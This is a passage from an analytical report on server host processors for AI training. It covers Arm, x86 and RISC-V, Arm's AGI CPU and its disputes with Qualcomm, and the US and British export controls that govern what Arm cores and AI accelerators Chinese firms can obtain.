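Arm's supporters emphasize its lower power use most. Counterpoint Research says Arm-based processors deliver up to twice the performance per watt of comparable x86 racks. Arm claims more than twice the performance per rack for its own chip, but Patrizio (2026) notes in *Arm expands AI chip push with Neoverse CSS N4 and AGI CPU* that this is an internal estimate. Phoronix published no power measurements with its first Vera results.

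Even if Arm's claim is right, the saving is modest in a training server. Eight H100s can draw 5,600 watts, and the two Intel processors that host them can draw another 700. Host processors that did the same work with half the power would save 350 watts, or about 6% of the total. That would help a data centre that can't get more electricity, but it doesn't determine who can train frontier models.

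PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA software run on both Arm and x86, so moving a training program to Arm mostly means installing a different version and testing it. Old programs are harder to move, especially if nobody has the source code, and this is a reason to keep some x86 processors. Counterpoint Research says that Amazon still uses x86 in some Trainium servers for compatibility.

Supply may be the biggest obstacle to a quick switch. Intel and AMD raised some of their prices in early 2026 as demand grew, and TrendForce reports that production problems could delay Intel's next two server processors until 2027. But Intel makes these chips in its own factories, while TSMC manufactures Vera, Graviton5, Cobalt 200 and the Arm AGI CPU, so Intel's chips could help a developer when TSMC is short of capacity.

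Switching would also become harder if Arm's share grew as fast as analysts expect. JPMorgan forecasts that Arm-based chips will rise from about 22% of server processors in 2025 to 43% in 2028, 郑 reports. Counterpoint Research expects Arm's share to reach at least 90% by 2029 in servers with custom accelerators. Intel and AMD could not replace all of those chips at short notice. How much power this gives Arm depends on its contracts with the companies that design the chips.

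### RISC-V as a way out

RISC-V is free to use, but a company still has to design a fast core and get a foundry to make it. Few have done so for servers. In 2023 researchers at the University of Edinburgh tested the SG2042, a 64-core RISC-V chip from the Chinese company Sophgo. The x86 server chips in their comparison were four to eight times as fast on programs that used many cores. In the group's 2025 tests, Sophgo's next chip, the SG2044, was up to 4.9 times as fast as the SG2042. That narrows the gap considerably, but x86 and Arm-based chips have improved too.

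Software support for RISC-V is improving. In October 2024, RISC-V's members agreed on a standard set of features called RVA23, which lets software companies write for many chips at once. Nvidia said in July 2025 that it was adapting CUDA to work with RISC-V hosts, and in January 2026 the American core designer SiFive said it would adopt Nvidia's fast links. A developer could probably train with RISC-V hosts if it had to, since training leaves so much host capacity unused. But it would spend a lot of engineering time on problems that x86 users solved years ago, and it would need many more chips for its sandboxes.

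Chinese companies have a better reason to make that effort, because no foreign owner can withdraw their right to use RISC-V. Alibaba introduced a RISC-V server core, the XuanTie C930, in early 2025, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences develops an open design called XiangShan. Reuters reported in March 2025 that eight Chinese government bodies were drafting guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V nationwide. At a conference in July 2026, Alibaba vice-president Qi Xiaoning said that companies around the world were still developing RISC-V together (Shen, 2026, *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*).

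Using a free instruction set such as RISC-V does not protect a company from other controls. In January 2025 the United States added Sophgo to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, after TSMC found that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched part of a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo could still use RISC-V, but it had lost TSMC, its best manufacturer.

Some American lawmakers want to restrict work on RISC-V. In October 2023 Republicans including Michael McCaul, Mike Gallagher and Marco Rubio, and the Democratic senator Mark Warner, urged the Biden administration to act. They worried that China was using an open technology, and the Americans who help develop it, to get around US chip controls. One proposal was to require Americans to get an export licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese organisations.

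The proposal covers people because the specification is already public, and US export rules generally exempt published information. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members who feared political interference. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks but had to avoid harming American companies in international RISC-V groups. Earlier controls on 5G technology had made it harder for American companies to help set standards.

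Restrictions could slow Chinese designers who rely on American colleagues for advice or software. They could also give Chinese companies more influence over the standard, which Nvidia and other American chip designers use in their own products. Even under a strict rule, China would still have the published specification and every core its engineers have already designed.

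## Can Arm favour its own chips over its customers' designs?

Arm now offers its own host processor, the AGI CPU, in competition with customers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which depend on it for new cores. Arm has a financial motive to favour its own chip, but contracts and the threat of losing customers hold it back.

### How Arm earns its money

Besides royalties, Arm earns fees for access to its designs, and many customers buy that access by subscription. A Total Access licence opens most of Arm's catalogue for an annual fee. Flexible Access lets smaller companies try designs cheaply and pay in full only for those they put into production. In its annual report, Arm counted 56 Total Access and 329 Flexible Access licences at the end of March 2026, up from 44 and 314 a year earlier. Arm negotiates architecture licences one by one.

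The annual figures below come from heise online and Arm's annual report, and the quarterly ones from Arm (2026) and 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026):

| Period | Royalties ($ million) | Licences and other ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2026 | about 2,600 | about 2,300 | 4,920 |
| April to June 2026 | 715 | 574 | 1,289 |
| July to September 2026 | 670 | 773 | 1,443 |

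Licence revenue rose 50% year on year in the latest quarter, but it depends heavily on when customers sign big contracts. The annual value of Arm's licence contracts, a steadier measure, rose only 12%. Royalties grew by 8% but missed analysts' forecast of $721 million because expensive memory had hurt smartphone sales, according to 羅 (2026) in *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%*. Royalties from data centres doubled.

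Arm's customers reported shipping just over 10 billion chips in that quarter, so the average royalty was less than seven cents. Most of these chips are cheap ones for phones, cars and household devices. A server processor earns Arm far more, but Arm keeps its rates confidential, so an example needs some assumptions. Suppose that a host processor is worth $3,000 and that the royalty is 2% under an architecture licence, 5% for one of Arm's core designs and 10% for a pre-assembled compute subsystem. Suppose also that Arm sells its own chip for $3,000 and that each one costs $1,500 to make. A cluster with 100,000 accelerators and one host for every two of them needs 50,000 hosts:

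| What the host processor uses | Arm's income per processor | Income from the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own cores | $60 | $3 million |
| Arm's core design | $150 | $7.5 million |
| Arm's compute subsystem | $300 | $15 million |
| Arm's finished chip | $1,500 after production costs | $75 million |

On these assumptions, Arm makes ten times as much from selling a chip as from licensing the cores in a customer's chip. This comparison overstates the advantage of selling chips, because it leaves out the cost of designing them and the risk of unsold stock. Licensing has hardly any production costs, and Arm's gross margin in the latest quarter was 97%.

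### The Arm AGI CPU

Arm designed the AGI CPU mainly for data centres that run AI agents. Its 136 cores draw up to 300 watts in total, or a little over two watts each. Techzine lists 12 channels of DDR5-8800 memory, which can deliver about 0.8 terabytes a second in total, and sixth-generation PCIe connections for accelerators and network cards. Each core runs one program thread at a time, whereas many x86 server cores run two, which compete for the same circuits. An air-cooled rack holds 60 of the chips. A liquid-cooled rack holds about 330, and those chips alone would draw roughly 100 kilowatts.

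Meta helped Arm develop the chip, and the two companies have agreed to work together on several more generations. Unlike the big cloud companies, Meta had not launched its own host processor, so the partnership let it influence a design without paying for a complete chip team.

At the launch, Arm also named OpenAI, Cloudflare, F5, SAP and SK Telecom as customers, along with the accelerator designers Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions. Lenovo, Supermicro and others build the servers. Arm later added Verda, a European cloud company. Oracle plans to offer the chip in its cloud.

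Arm has more orders than finished chips. In May 2026 it reported demand of more than $2 billion for the two financial years to March 2028, over twice its estimate at the launch. But Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive, said supply would become a problem beyond the first $1 billion, and Quartz (2026) reported that Arm's shares fell 5.6% before the market opened. By November Arm had arranged more supply and was more confident of selling up to $2 billion of chips. That amount would buy about 670,000 processors at $3,000 each.

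Arm described commercial systems as available in May, but in November it expected the first commercial deliveries between January and March 2027. The earlier systems were presumably for testing. Most of the $2 billion would therefore have to come in the following 12 months. Converge Digest reports a much higher forecast of about $15 billion a year by the financial year to March 2031, three times Arm's entire revenue in the year to March 2026.

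### What Arm could gain from treating rivals badly

A supplier that competes with its customers can hurt them without refusing to sell. Arm could give its own chip team a new core a year before anyone else, answer a rival's technical questions slowly, or raise the royalty on its best cores until rivals' chips look expensive next to its own. It may also learn customers' plans early, because chip designers have to discuss future products with Arm to get the right cores.

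The example above gives a rough idea of when this would pay. Suppose Arm delays a core, so a cloud company deploys 100 fewer of its own processors. Arm loses 100 royalties of $150, or $15,000. It earns that back if the cloud company or its customers buy ten of Arm's chips instead, even if the other 90 sales go to Intel and AMD. For a customer that uses a compute subsystem, Arm would need 20 sales. Competition economists use similar calculations when a supplier wants to merge with a rival of one of its customers.

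However, the sum covers only one generation of chips. A cloud company that Arm had let down would be unlikely to want its next processor from Arm, and could take its future designs elsewhere. Arm says its share of servers at the largest cloud companies rose from 15% in 2024 to more than 50% in 2025, and it expects more than 60% by the end of 2026. Most of those servers contain chips designed by the cloud companies or Nvidia. By favouring its own chips, Arm would risk a fast-growing royalty business for a product it has barely begun to ship. It would have a much stronger incentive to do so if the AGI CPU did bring in $15 billion a year.

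Long contracts protect some customers. Nvidia has a 20-year licence, and Qualcomm's architecture licence runs until 2033, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elmarasztalták az Armot a Qualcomm elleni perben* (2026). But a contract doesn't necessarily fix the price of cores that Arm has yet to design. Companies with their own cores, such as Nvidia with Olympus, avoid that problem, though they still need Arm's specifications and compatibility tests. Customers can also switch to x86 or, with more work, to RISC-V. Designing a new chip takes years, so the threat of leaving restrains Arm's prices more for the next generation than for the current one.

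Arm's record with its latest cores does not suggest favouritism so far. It offered Neoverse V3, the core in the AGI CPU, to customers in February 2024, two years before it announced its own chip. Amazon announced Graviton5, with the same core, in December 2025. Arm has since launched a compute subsystem, Neoverse CSS N4, for licensees. The AGI CPU is Arm's first chip, so a better test will be whether customers can still get Arm's newest cores as early once its second and third versions compete with their own chips.

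### SoftBank and Nvidia's failed takeover

Regulators examined a similar conflict of interest before Arm sold any chips. The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for about $32 billion and agreed in September 2020 to sell it to Nvidia for $40 billion in cash and shares. Nvidia would then have owned the designs that many of its competitors used.

The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm in December 2021. It argued that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken competitors in data-centre processors, networking chips and driver-assistance systems for cars. It also feared that Nvidia would see confidential information that competitors had given Arm, and that Arm would stop developing technology that didn't suit Nvidia. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had similar concerns, and the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation. Nvidia promised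 to keep licensing Arm's designs openly, but the British authority did not believe that such a promise would solve the problem.

Nvidia and SoftBank called off the sale of Arm in February 2022, before any court had ruled on the FTC's arguments. SoftBank kept a $1.25 billion deposit and Nvidia kept its 20-year Arm licence. SoftBank listed Arm on the stock market in September 2023 but kept about 90% of the shares.

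SoftBank is still the controlling shareholder, and Arm warns investors that SoftBank's interests may conflict with theirs. Customers have reason to worry too, because in 2025 SoftBank bought Ampere, an American company that sells Arm-based server processors, for $6.5 billion. A company that designs its own Arm-based processor may now have to compete with both Arm and Ampere, which have the same owner. SoftBank is also a major investor in OpenAI, one of the AGI CPU's first customers.

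The objections of 2021 apply almost unchanged to Arm's own chip business, but regulators have less legal power to act on them. They can block a merger because it might harm competition. Arm entered the chip market legally, without buying another company, so regulators now have to prove that it has actually harmed competition.

### Arm against Qualcomm

The longest dispute began with Nuvia, a start-up that was designing server cores under an architecture licence from Arm. Qualcomm bought Nuvia in 2021 for $1.4 billion and used its work in a new core, Oryon, for laptops and phones. Arm argued that Nuvia's licence could not pass to Qualcomm without Arm's consent. It ended the licence in 2022 and sued, asking the court to make Qualcomm destroy the designs. Qualcomm replied that its own architecture licence covered them. Arm also stood to lose revenue, because Qualcomm paid lower royalties than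 Nuvia had agreed to.

In December 2024, a Delaware jury decided that Qualcomm had not broken Nuvia's licence and that Qualcomm's own licence covered the new chips. The jury could not agree on whether Nuvia had broken its licence, so Judge Maryellen Noreika declared a mistrial on that question and encouraged the companies to settle, according to Business Reporter.

The trial also revealed internal documents in which Arm called Qualcomm's contract "bombproof", according to ABI Research. ABI also describes evidence that Arm's management had considered designing chips itself and raising royalties by 300% to 400%, the two steps that customers fear most. This evidence does not show that Arm imposed the royalty increase.

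In September 2025 Noreika dismissed Arm's last claim and refused to overturn the jury's verdict. Qualcomm (2025) called the ruling a "complete victory". Qualcomm's lawyers at Paul, Weiss point out that Haas had testified to record licensing and royalty revenue after Arm ended Nuvia's licence, which made it hard to argue that Qualcomm had done Arm much damage. Arm said it would appeal, according to The Register's *Judge dismisses Arm's last legal claim against Qualcomm*.

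In October 2024, during the Nuvia case, Arm also gave 60 days' notice that it would cancel Qualcomm's main licence. Cancellation could have stopped Qualcomm from selling most of its processors. Arm withdrew the notice in January 2025.

Qualcomm's own case against Arm went to trial in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2* reports that Qualcomm alleged Arm had withheld software fixes and compatibility tests and refused to offer reasonable licence terms. Without the tests, a designer can't be sure that existing Arm software will run correctly on its core. If Arm can withhold them, even a company with its own cores and a long contract is vulnerable.

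On 13 October the jury found that Arm had breached Qualcomm's architecture licence and intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta. It rejected the other four claims and awarded $1 for each of the two it accepted. EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* (2026) reports that Arm disputed Qualcomm's account and argued that Qualcomm had not proved significant financial harm. Both companies declared victory, and Arm said in a statement that it "welcomes favorable jury verdict".

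The finding about Meta is the most troubling for other chip designers, because Meta is also Arm's lead partner on the AGI CPU. But the jury did not have to decide whether Arm interfered in order to sell its own chip, and the $1 award suggests that jurors saw little proof of lost sales.

Qualcomm may gain most from a clause in the licence. It wants to use the breach to stop paying royalties for up to five years, and Noreika had not yet decided in late October whether it may, according to Design & Reuse's *Qualcomm Wins Key Claims Against Arm, but Damages Total Just $2*. Qualcomm accounted for 11% of Arm's revenue in Arm's 2023 share prospectus. The same share of last year's revenue would be about $540 million, part of it licence fees, so five years without royalties could cost Arm up to $2.7 billion. Qualcomm has also been preparing to depend less on Arm, and in October it bought Akeana, a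 start-up that designs RISC-V cores.

### The competition investigations

In March 2025 Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm had complained to the European Commission, the FTC and South Korea's Fair Trade Commission that Arm was restricting access to its technology. Arm called the allegations a desperate attempt to gain an advantage in a commercial dispute.

South Korean officials inspected Arm's Seoul office in November 2025 as part of an inquiry into its licensing. In May 2026 the press reported that the FTC was also investigating Arm. Both authorities were still gathering evidence at last report. An inspection or investigation does not mean that Arm has broken the law. Qualcomm, the main complainant, stands to gain if the authorities restrain Arm, its supplier.

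American law usually lets a company choose whom it deals with, even if it has a monopoly. Courts have made an exception when a company ended a long and profitable relationship to weaken a competitor, and Qualcomm's account of Arm's decades of open licensing fits that exception well. South Korea and the European Union put stricter duties on dominant companies.

An authority would first have to show that Arm is dominant. That is easy in smartphones, where practically every processor runs Arm's instruction set. In servers, Intel and AMD still supplied most processors in 2025, so Arm can reasonably argue that a cloud company has a choice. That argument weakens as Arm's share grows.

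### What would change for AI developers

If courts and regulators left Arm free to favour its own chip, AI developers would be less affected than phone-chip makers. In the example, the royalty on a host processor is $150, so a 300% increase would add $450 to the host's cost. Nvidia's GB300 racks have one host for every two GPUs, so this would add $225 per GPU, or about half a percent of the GPU's estimated price.

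For a phone-chip maker, the processor is the main product. If a phone chip sells for $50 and carries a 5% royalty, the same increase would add $7.50 to its cost. A company that made a $25 profit on each chip would lose 30% of it unless it could raise its price. It would also have no alternative to Arm, since phone software depends on Arm's instruction set much more than AI software does.

Late cores would not hurt AI developers much either, because host processors sit mostly idle during training. Losing a licence would be more serious. If Arm ended a cloud company's licence and won the kind of order it sought against Nuvia, the company would have to stop using its own host processor in new servers and buy from Intel or AMD, whose processors are already in short supply. That could delay new clusters of Trainium chips or TPUs, and Anthropic depends on both. Nvidia's customers are safer because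 Nvidia has its own cores and a long licence.

A decision against Arm would have smaller effects on training. Regulators could require Arm to offer its cores on equal terms or to keep its chip designers away from customers' plans. Either would help Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep designing host processors, and might make computing slightly cheaper for the developers who rent from them. If Noreika suspended Qualcomm's royalties, Qualcomm would gain a cost advantage over MediaTek, its main competitor in Android phones. Arm would lose income that helps pay for new cores, and would have more reason to seek profits from its own chips.

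## What do export rules let Chinese firms get from Arm?

Arm needs government permission to give Chinese customers its fastest core designs. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm could not license its latest Neoverse V cores to Alibaba, because Arm had concluded that the American and British governments would not approve the export. In September 2026, however, Arm announced that Lenovo and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud company, would use its AGI CPU. That chip has Neoverse V3 cores, which are newer than the ones Arm could not license to Alibaba.

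The likely explanation is that export rules classify the design of a core separately from a chip containing that core. Sending the design to China requires an export licence if the core is fast enough, but selling the finished chip to an ordinary Chinese company usually does not.

### What Alibaba could not license

In 2021, Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, unveiled the Yitian 710, a 128-core server processor that uses Arm's Neoverse N2 cores, from the more economical N series. Chinese companies could not get the faster V1 or V2, according to a Reuters summary of a Financial Times story, carried by Rappler. This was the first known case of Arm deciding that it could not export its most advanced designs to China.

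Amazon was already using V-series cores in its own processors, so Alibaba's cloud business had to compete using slower processors. "We feel that the western world sees us as second-class people," a T-Head engineer told the Financial Times, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls*. A source close to Arm said Arm was working with Alibaba on designs that would meet Alibaba's needs and comply with the export rules.

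When Arm prepared to sell shares in 2023, it wrote that its fastest Neoverse processor "meets or exceeds performance thresholds" in American and British export rules, as quoted in eeNews Europe's *ARM flags Neoverse risk of China technology restrictions*. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that Arm thought it "unlikely" that either government would grant an export licence, and that it met some of the Chinese demand with cores below the thresholds. The quoted passages do not name the thresholds.

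### A limit of four results per cycle

The Financial Times' sources traced the restriction to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement to control exports of weapons and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, Britain and Russia, but not China. They agree on common lists by consensus and then write them into their own laws, as the US did in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and the Arrangement cannot block a sale.

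The entry that best fits Arm's case is 3E002, which has the same number on the American and British lists. In the US version in force in August 2026, from eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, it covers technology for developing or producing certain processor cores. One of its tests is whether the core can produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle. (Floating-point numbers are the kind that scientific programs use for fractions and very large values.)

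Most of these results come from a core's vector units, which perform the same operation on several numbers at once. A 128-bit unit holds two 64-bit numbers, so two such units produce four results per cycle. A 256-bit unit holds four, so two of them produce eight. Arm's server cores compare as follows:

| Core | Vector units | 64-bit results per cycle | More than four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoverse N2 | Two of 128 bits | 4 | No |
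| Neoverse V1 | Two of 256 bits | 8 | Yes |
| Neoverse V2 | Four of 128 bits | 8 | Yes |

The limit falls between the core Alibaba has and the ones it could not get. The entry has two other tests, one for signal processing and one for specialised vector processors. The vector processor test requires vector registers that hold at least 32 numbers. At 32 bits per number, that is 1,024 bits, four times the width of the V1's registers.

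Modern cores can multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, and the count depends on whether officials treat this as one result or two. If they counted it as two, the N2 would produce eight results per cycle and need a licence too. Alibaba's use of the N2 suggests that they count it as one.

A second uncertainty is the scope of the entry's exemption for technology for "multimedia extensions". Vector instructions in ordinary processors were originally meant for sound and video, so a company could argue that all of them qualify. Arm evidently does not think this argument would cover the V series.

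Tom's Hardware also blamed the US supercomputer rule of October 2022. That rule may have made an American licence even harder to get, but it does not explain why Arm expected Britain to refuse. Entry 3E002 explains both refusals and why Arm could still license its N series, but this remains an inference without a statement from Arm or either government that names the entry.

Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies cannot license the V3, and does not mention a cut-down version. A reader of its article *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China* quoted Arm's technical manual, which allows a V3 core to have either two or four 128-bit vector units. A core with two would produce only four results per cycle, so Arm might be able to license the V3 to Chinese designers if it removed the four-unit option from the design files.

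### Why both British and American law apply

Arm has its headquarters in Cambridge, so it needs a British licence to send a listed design from Britain to China. Arm also develops processors in the United States, notably in Austin, Texas, and technology developed there remains subject to US rules after it leaves the country. US rules can also cover a design developed elsewhere if controlled American technology makes up more than a quarter of its value.

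Either the American or the British government can stop Arm from transferring a high-performance core to a Chinese firm. Arm could not avoid the American rule by moving all its design work to Britain, because Britain controls the same kind of core. In 2025 Britain updated its controls on high-performance cores to match the American ones, according to eeNews Europe's *Farewell Cortex as ARM looks to product rebranding and China risks*.

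The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists are slow to change because all members must agree, and Russia can block new entries. The United States, Britain and other allies have therefore agreed on some recent controls outside the Arrangement, including those on quantum computers. They could add limits on processor cores in the same way.

### Why Arm can sell the finished chip

Finished processors fall under a separate entry on the US export control list, 3A991. This entry covers practically every modern processor and sets no limit on results per cycle. It controls them only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not require a licence for ordinary sales to China.

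There is also a test for whole computers, in entry 4A003. It applies above 70 "weighted teraflops", which for ordinary processors means trillions of 64-bit operations per second multiplied by 0.3. This measure counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. Arm has not published the AGI CPU's floating-point speed, but the V3 manual allows an estimate. With four 128-bit vector units, each core would perform 16 operations per cycle:

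136 cores × 16 operations × 3.7 billion cycles per second ≈ 8 trillion operations per second

Multiplying by 0.3 gives each chip 2.4 weighted teraflops, so a server with two would have 4.8, about a fifteenth of the limit. Governments have repeatedly raised this limit as computers have improved, including in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). The AGI CPU is also much too slow at AI arithmetic to count as a restricted accelerator.

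Whether a sale needs a licence can still depend on the buyer and the purpose. Since 2003 the US has required a licence to sell processors for military use in China and some other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). The current threshold is 5 billion operations per second, and the AGI CPU performs about 1,600 times that. A supplier would also need a licence to sell to a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei.

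The supercomputer rule of 2022 is a more serious obstacle for AI training. It covers ordinary processors if the seller knows they will go into a Chinese machine that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 12,400 AGI CPUs would reach the 64-bit threshold. They would fill just over 200 of Arm's air-cooled racks, and the rule's volume limit would hold about 800 racks of ordinary size.

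A training cluster would reach the limit much sooner, with fewer than 3,000 H100s, because the accelerators count too. A supplier that knew its host processors were going into such a cluster in China might therefore need a licence for them, even though it could sell the same processors freely for other uses. How far the rule reaches depends partly on whether officials treat a cloud company's servers as one machine.

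Tom's Hardware concludes that the AGI CPU complies with current export controls. The control entries for processors and computers support that conclusion, but they do not establish that every use in China is legal. British law is less of an obstacle to supplying the finished chip than to supplying the design, because TSMC can ship the chips without sending them through Britain.

Washington could tighten the rules for finished CPUs, but Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, told Reuters in June 2026 that banning CPUs used for AI would be nearly impossible. Officials can limit GPUs by speed and memory bandwidth, he argued, but many kinds of computer use the same CPUs, so "they would have to limit everything", according to Stockopedia's *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*.

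Haas has an interest in this argument, and it is only partly right. Officials would struggle to distinguish an AI processor by its specifications, but they could name particular buyers or require a licence for every large data-centre order. The rules would also have to cover Intel and AMD, or Chinese companies would buy x86 processors instead.

### What ByteDance and Lenovo have agreed to

Soon after Arm launched the AGI CPU in March 2026, Haas said he expected demand for it to be as strong in China as in the rest of the world. At an event in Shanghai on 8 September, Arm named Lenovo and Volcano Engine as partners. Caixin's *Arm Lands Lenovo, ByteDance Unit as First China Customers for AGI Chip* (2026) describes them as the chip's first Chinese customers.

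Lenovo had already been offering AGI CPU servers for order since March, according to Arm (2026). Server makers buy processors mainly to resell them, so Lenovo's orders do not show how many of the chips will stay in China.

Volcano Engine plans to use Arm's AGI CPU to run sandboxes for AI agents. Caixin's *ARM的自研AI CPU获联想、字节跳动两大中国客户* (2026) said the first sandboxes were already on the market, but TechNode's *ByteDance’s Volcano Engine to bring Arm AGI CPU-powered agentic sandboxes to market* (2026) described them as planned.

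The second version is more likely. A Volcano Engine manager told Caixin that the company's "early evaluation" showed good potential, and an Arm executive told 郑 that Volcano Engine would announce the timetable later. Caixin reports that Arm had delivered the first AGI CPUs to several customers by late July. Those were probably for testing, because in November Arm still expected commercial deliveries to start in early 2027.

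A third Chinese partner, New Unigroup, has a broader agreement that covers compute subsystems as well as the AGI CPU, 郑 reports. A subsystem is a design, so the limit on cores applies to it. Arm launched its newest subsystem, the Neoverse CSS N4, at the same Shanghai event, with up to 128 cores per die. If the N4 keeps the N2's two 128-bit vector units, Chinese companies could license it without an export licence under the four-result test.

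ByteDance is also designing its own host processor. It has used an early version since late 2025 and wants to mass-produce the next one in the second half of 2027, according to *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026). Qualcomm is helping with the design and with getting factory capacity. Chen does not say which instruction set the processor uses. Any Qualcomm core design given to ByteDance would have to pass the same tests as Arm's.

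### What Chinese firms already have

Huawei depends much less on Arm's core designs. It introduced its Kunpeng 920 server processor in January 2019, with up to 64 cores that its own engineers designed under an architecture licence. Four months later the US put Huawei on the Entity List, and Arm told its staff to suspend work with the company because Arm's designs contained American technology.

In October 2019 Arm concluded that its current architecture and the next one were of British origin, so it could keep licensing them to Huawei. The type of licence matters because an architecture licence gives Huawei the instruction set, while Huawei's own engineers supply the part that 3E002 controls.

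Huawei's Kunpeng processors already serve as hosts for AI accelerators. Its CloudMatrix 384 system combines 192 Kunpengs with 384 Ascend accelerators, or one host for every two accelerators, the same ratio as in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. In September 2025 Huawei announced a successor to the current Kunpeng, with up to 192 cores, for the end of 2026. Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing, because TSMC stopped making its chips in 2020.

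Alibaba and other Chinese N-series licensees may also struggle to get good chips made, even though they have the right to use the cores. A US rule of January 2025 requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip for a Chinese designer is a restricted AI chip. A foundry or approved packaging company can overcome this presumption, for example by confirming that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Alibaba's Yitian 710 has 60 billion, too many to qualify this way.

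Most Chinese customers get Arm's designs through Arm China, a separate company that Arm does not control. Arm set it up in 2018 by selling 51% of its Chinese subsidiary to a group of investors for $775 million. Two years later the board voted to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, but he kept the company's official seal, which gave him legal authority to act for it, and he stayed in charge until 2022. Arm then transferred most of its remaining interest to SoftBank and kept just under 5%.

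Arm China also develops its own products, including small AI processors. The controls still apply to it, so Arm needs an export licence to send it a restricted core, as it would for Alibaba. Anything Arm China already holds is harder to take back. During the dispute with Wu, Arm could not even replace him as Arm China's manager.

China provided $749 million of Arm's $4.01 billion in revenue in the year to March 2025, or about 19%, according to Stock Analysis' *Arm Holdings plc (ARM)*. Arm therefore has good reason to keep offering cores just below the export limit, and to sell finished chips to customers that want more.

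AMD's agreement with the Chinese company Hygon shows why governments treat designs more strictly. In 2016 AMD agreed to license its first-generation Zen core to joint ventures with a Chinese partner for $293 million plus royalties. In 2018 Hygon began producing x86 server processors based on that core. AMD said it had briefed several US agencies beforehand and that none had objected.

In June 2019 the US put Hygon and its partners on the Entity List, and AMD provided no later generations of its chip design. But Hygon kept the original design, developed it further and still sells server processors. If AMD had sold Hygon only finished chips, the US could have cut off the supply completely.

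### How much the limits have held back training

The restriction on V-series cores has probably made Chinese cloud companies lose some business, but it has done little to slow AI training. In 2021 Arm estimated that the V1 would do 50% more work per clock cycle than its older N1 core, and the N2 40% more, which put the V1 only about 7% ahead of the N2 on ordinary software. The V1's big advantage is in vector arithmetic, where it produces twice as many 64-bit results as the N2, but in a training cluster the accelerators do that kind of work.

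Text training leaves most host cores idle, so slightly slower cores rarely delay the accelerators. Reinforcement learning needs more host cores, but 235 Yitian 710 chips would provide 30,000, the number DeepSeek uses to run its sandboxes. Chinese companies can also buy AMD's processors.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and blames export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. The limits on Arm's cores could explain very little of that gap, because a laboratory that cannot get enough accelerators gains almost nothing from a better host processor.

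The controls may do more to hinder their original target, supercomputers for military research. Weapons simulations depend heavily on 64-bit arithmetic, and a machine built entirely from host processors would benefit directly from the V series. But Chinese designers have alternatives, since Huawei and Phytium both design their own Arm-based cores. The US put Phytium on the Entity List in 2021 for its work on military supercomputers.

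Chinese developers would be more exposed if Washington restricted finished processors from Arm, Intel and AMD together. They would then depend on Kunpeng, Hygon and whatever N-series chips they could get made. These might all need the same advanced factory capacity as Chinese accelerators, so a shortage of host processors could reduce the number of AI chips China produces, even though the hosts do little of the training.

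## Which AI chips do US rules let Chinese developers buy?

An ordinary Chinese company can buy Arm's finished host processor without an American export licence. But on 9 December 2026, Nvidia needed a licence from BIS to sell Chinese developers its H200 accelerator, which went on sale in 2024, or slower ones. It could not sell them its two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin. BIS decides which chips to control mainly by scoring their arithmetic speed. It has changed this test, or its policy on the chips that fail it, almost every year since 2022.

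### How the rules score a chip

Data-centre accelerators have their own entry on the US control list, 3A090. The score is called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the rules use the highest.

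BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon and a density of 19.4. A designer could split it into four smaller chips with a TPP of about 4,000 each and sell them as a set, but each chip would still have a density of 19.4, so a density limit would still cover them.

The entry has a strict group, 3A090.a, and a milder one, 3A090.b. A data-centre chip belongs to a group if it meets both conditions in any one row:

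| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

These are the scores of some well-known chips:

| Chip | 16-bit operations (trillions a second) | TPP | Density | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 5,000 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
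| Nvidia H100 and H800 | 990 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,370 | 2.9 | None |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 22 | 3A090.a |

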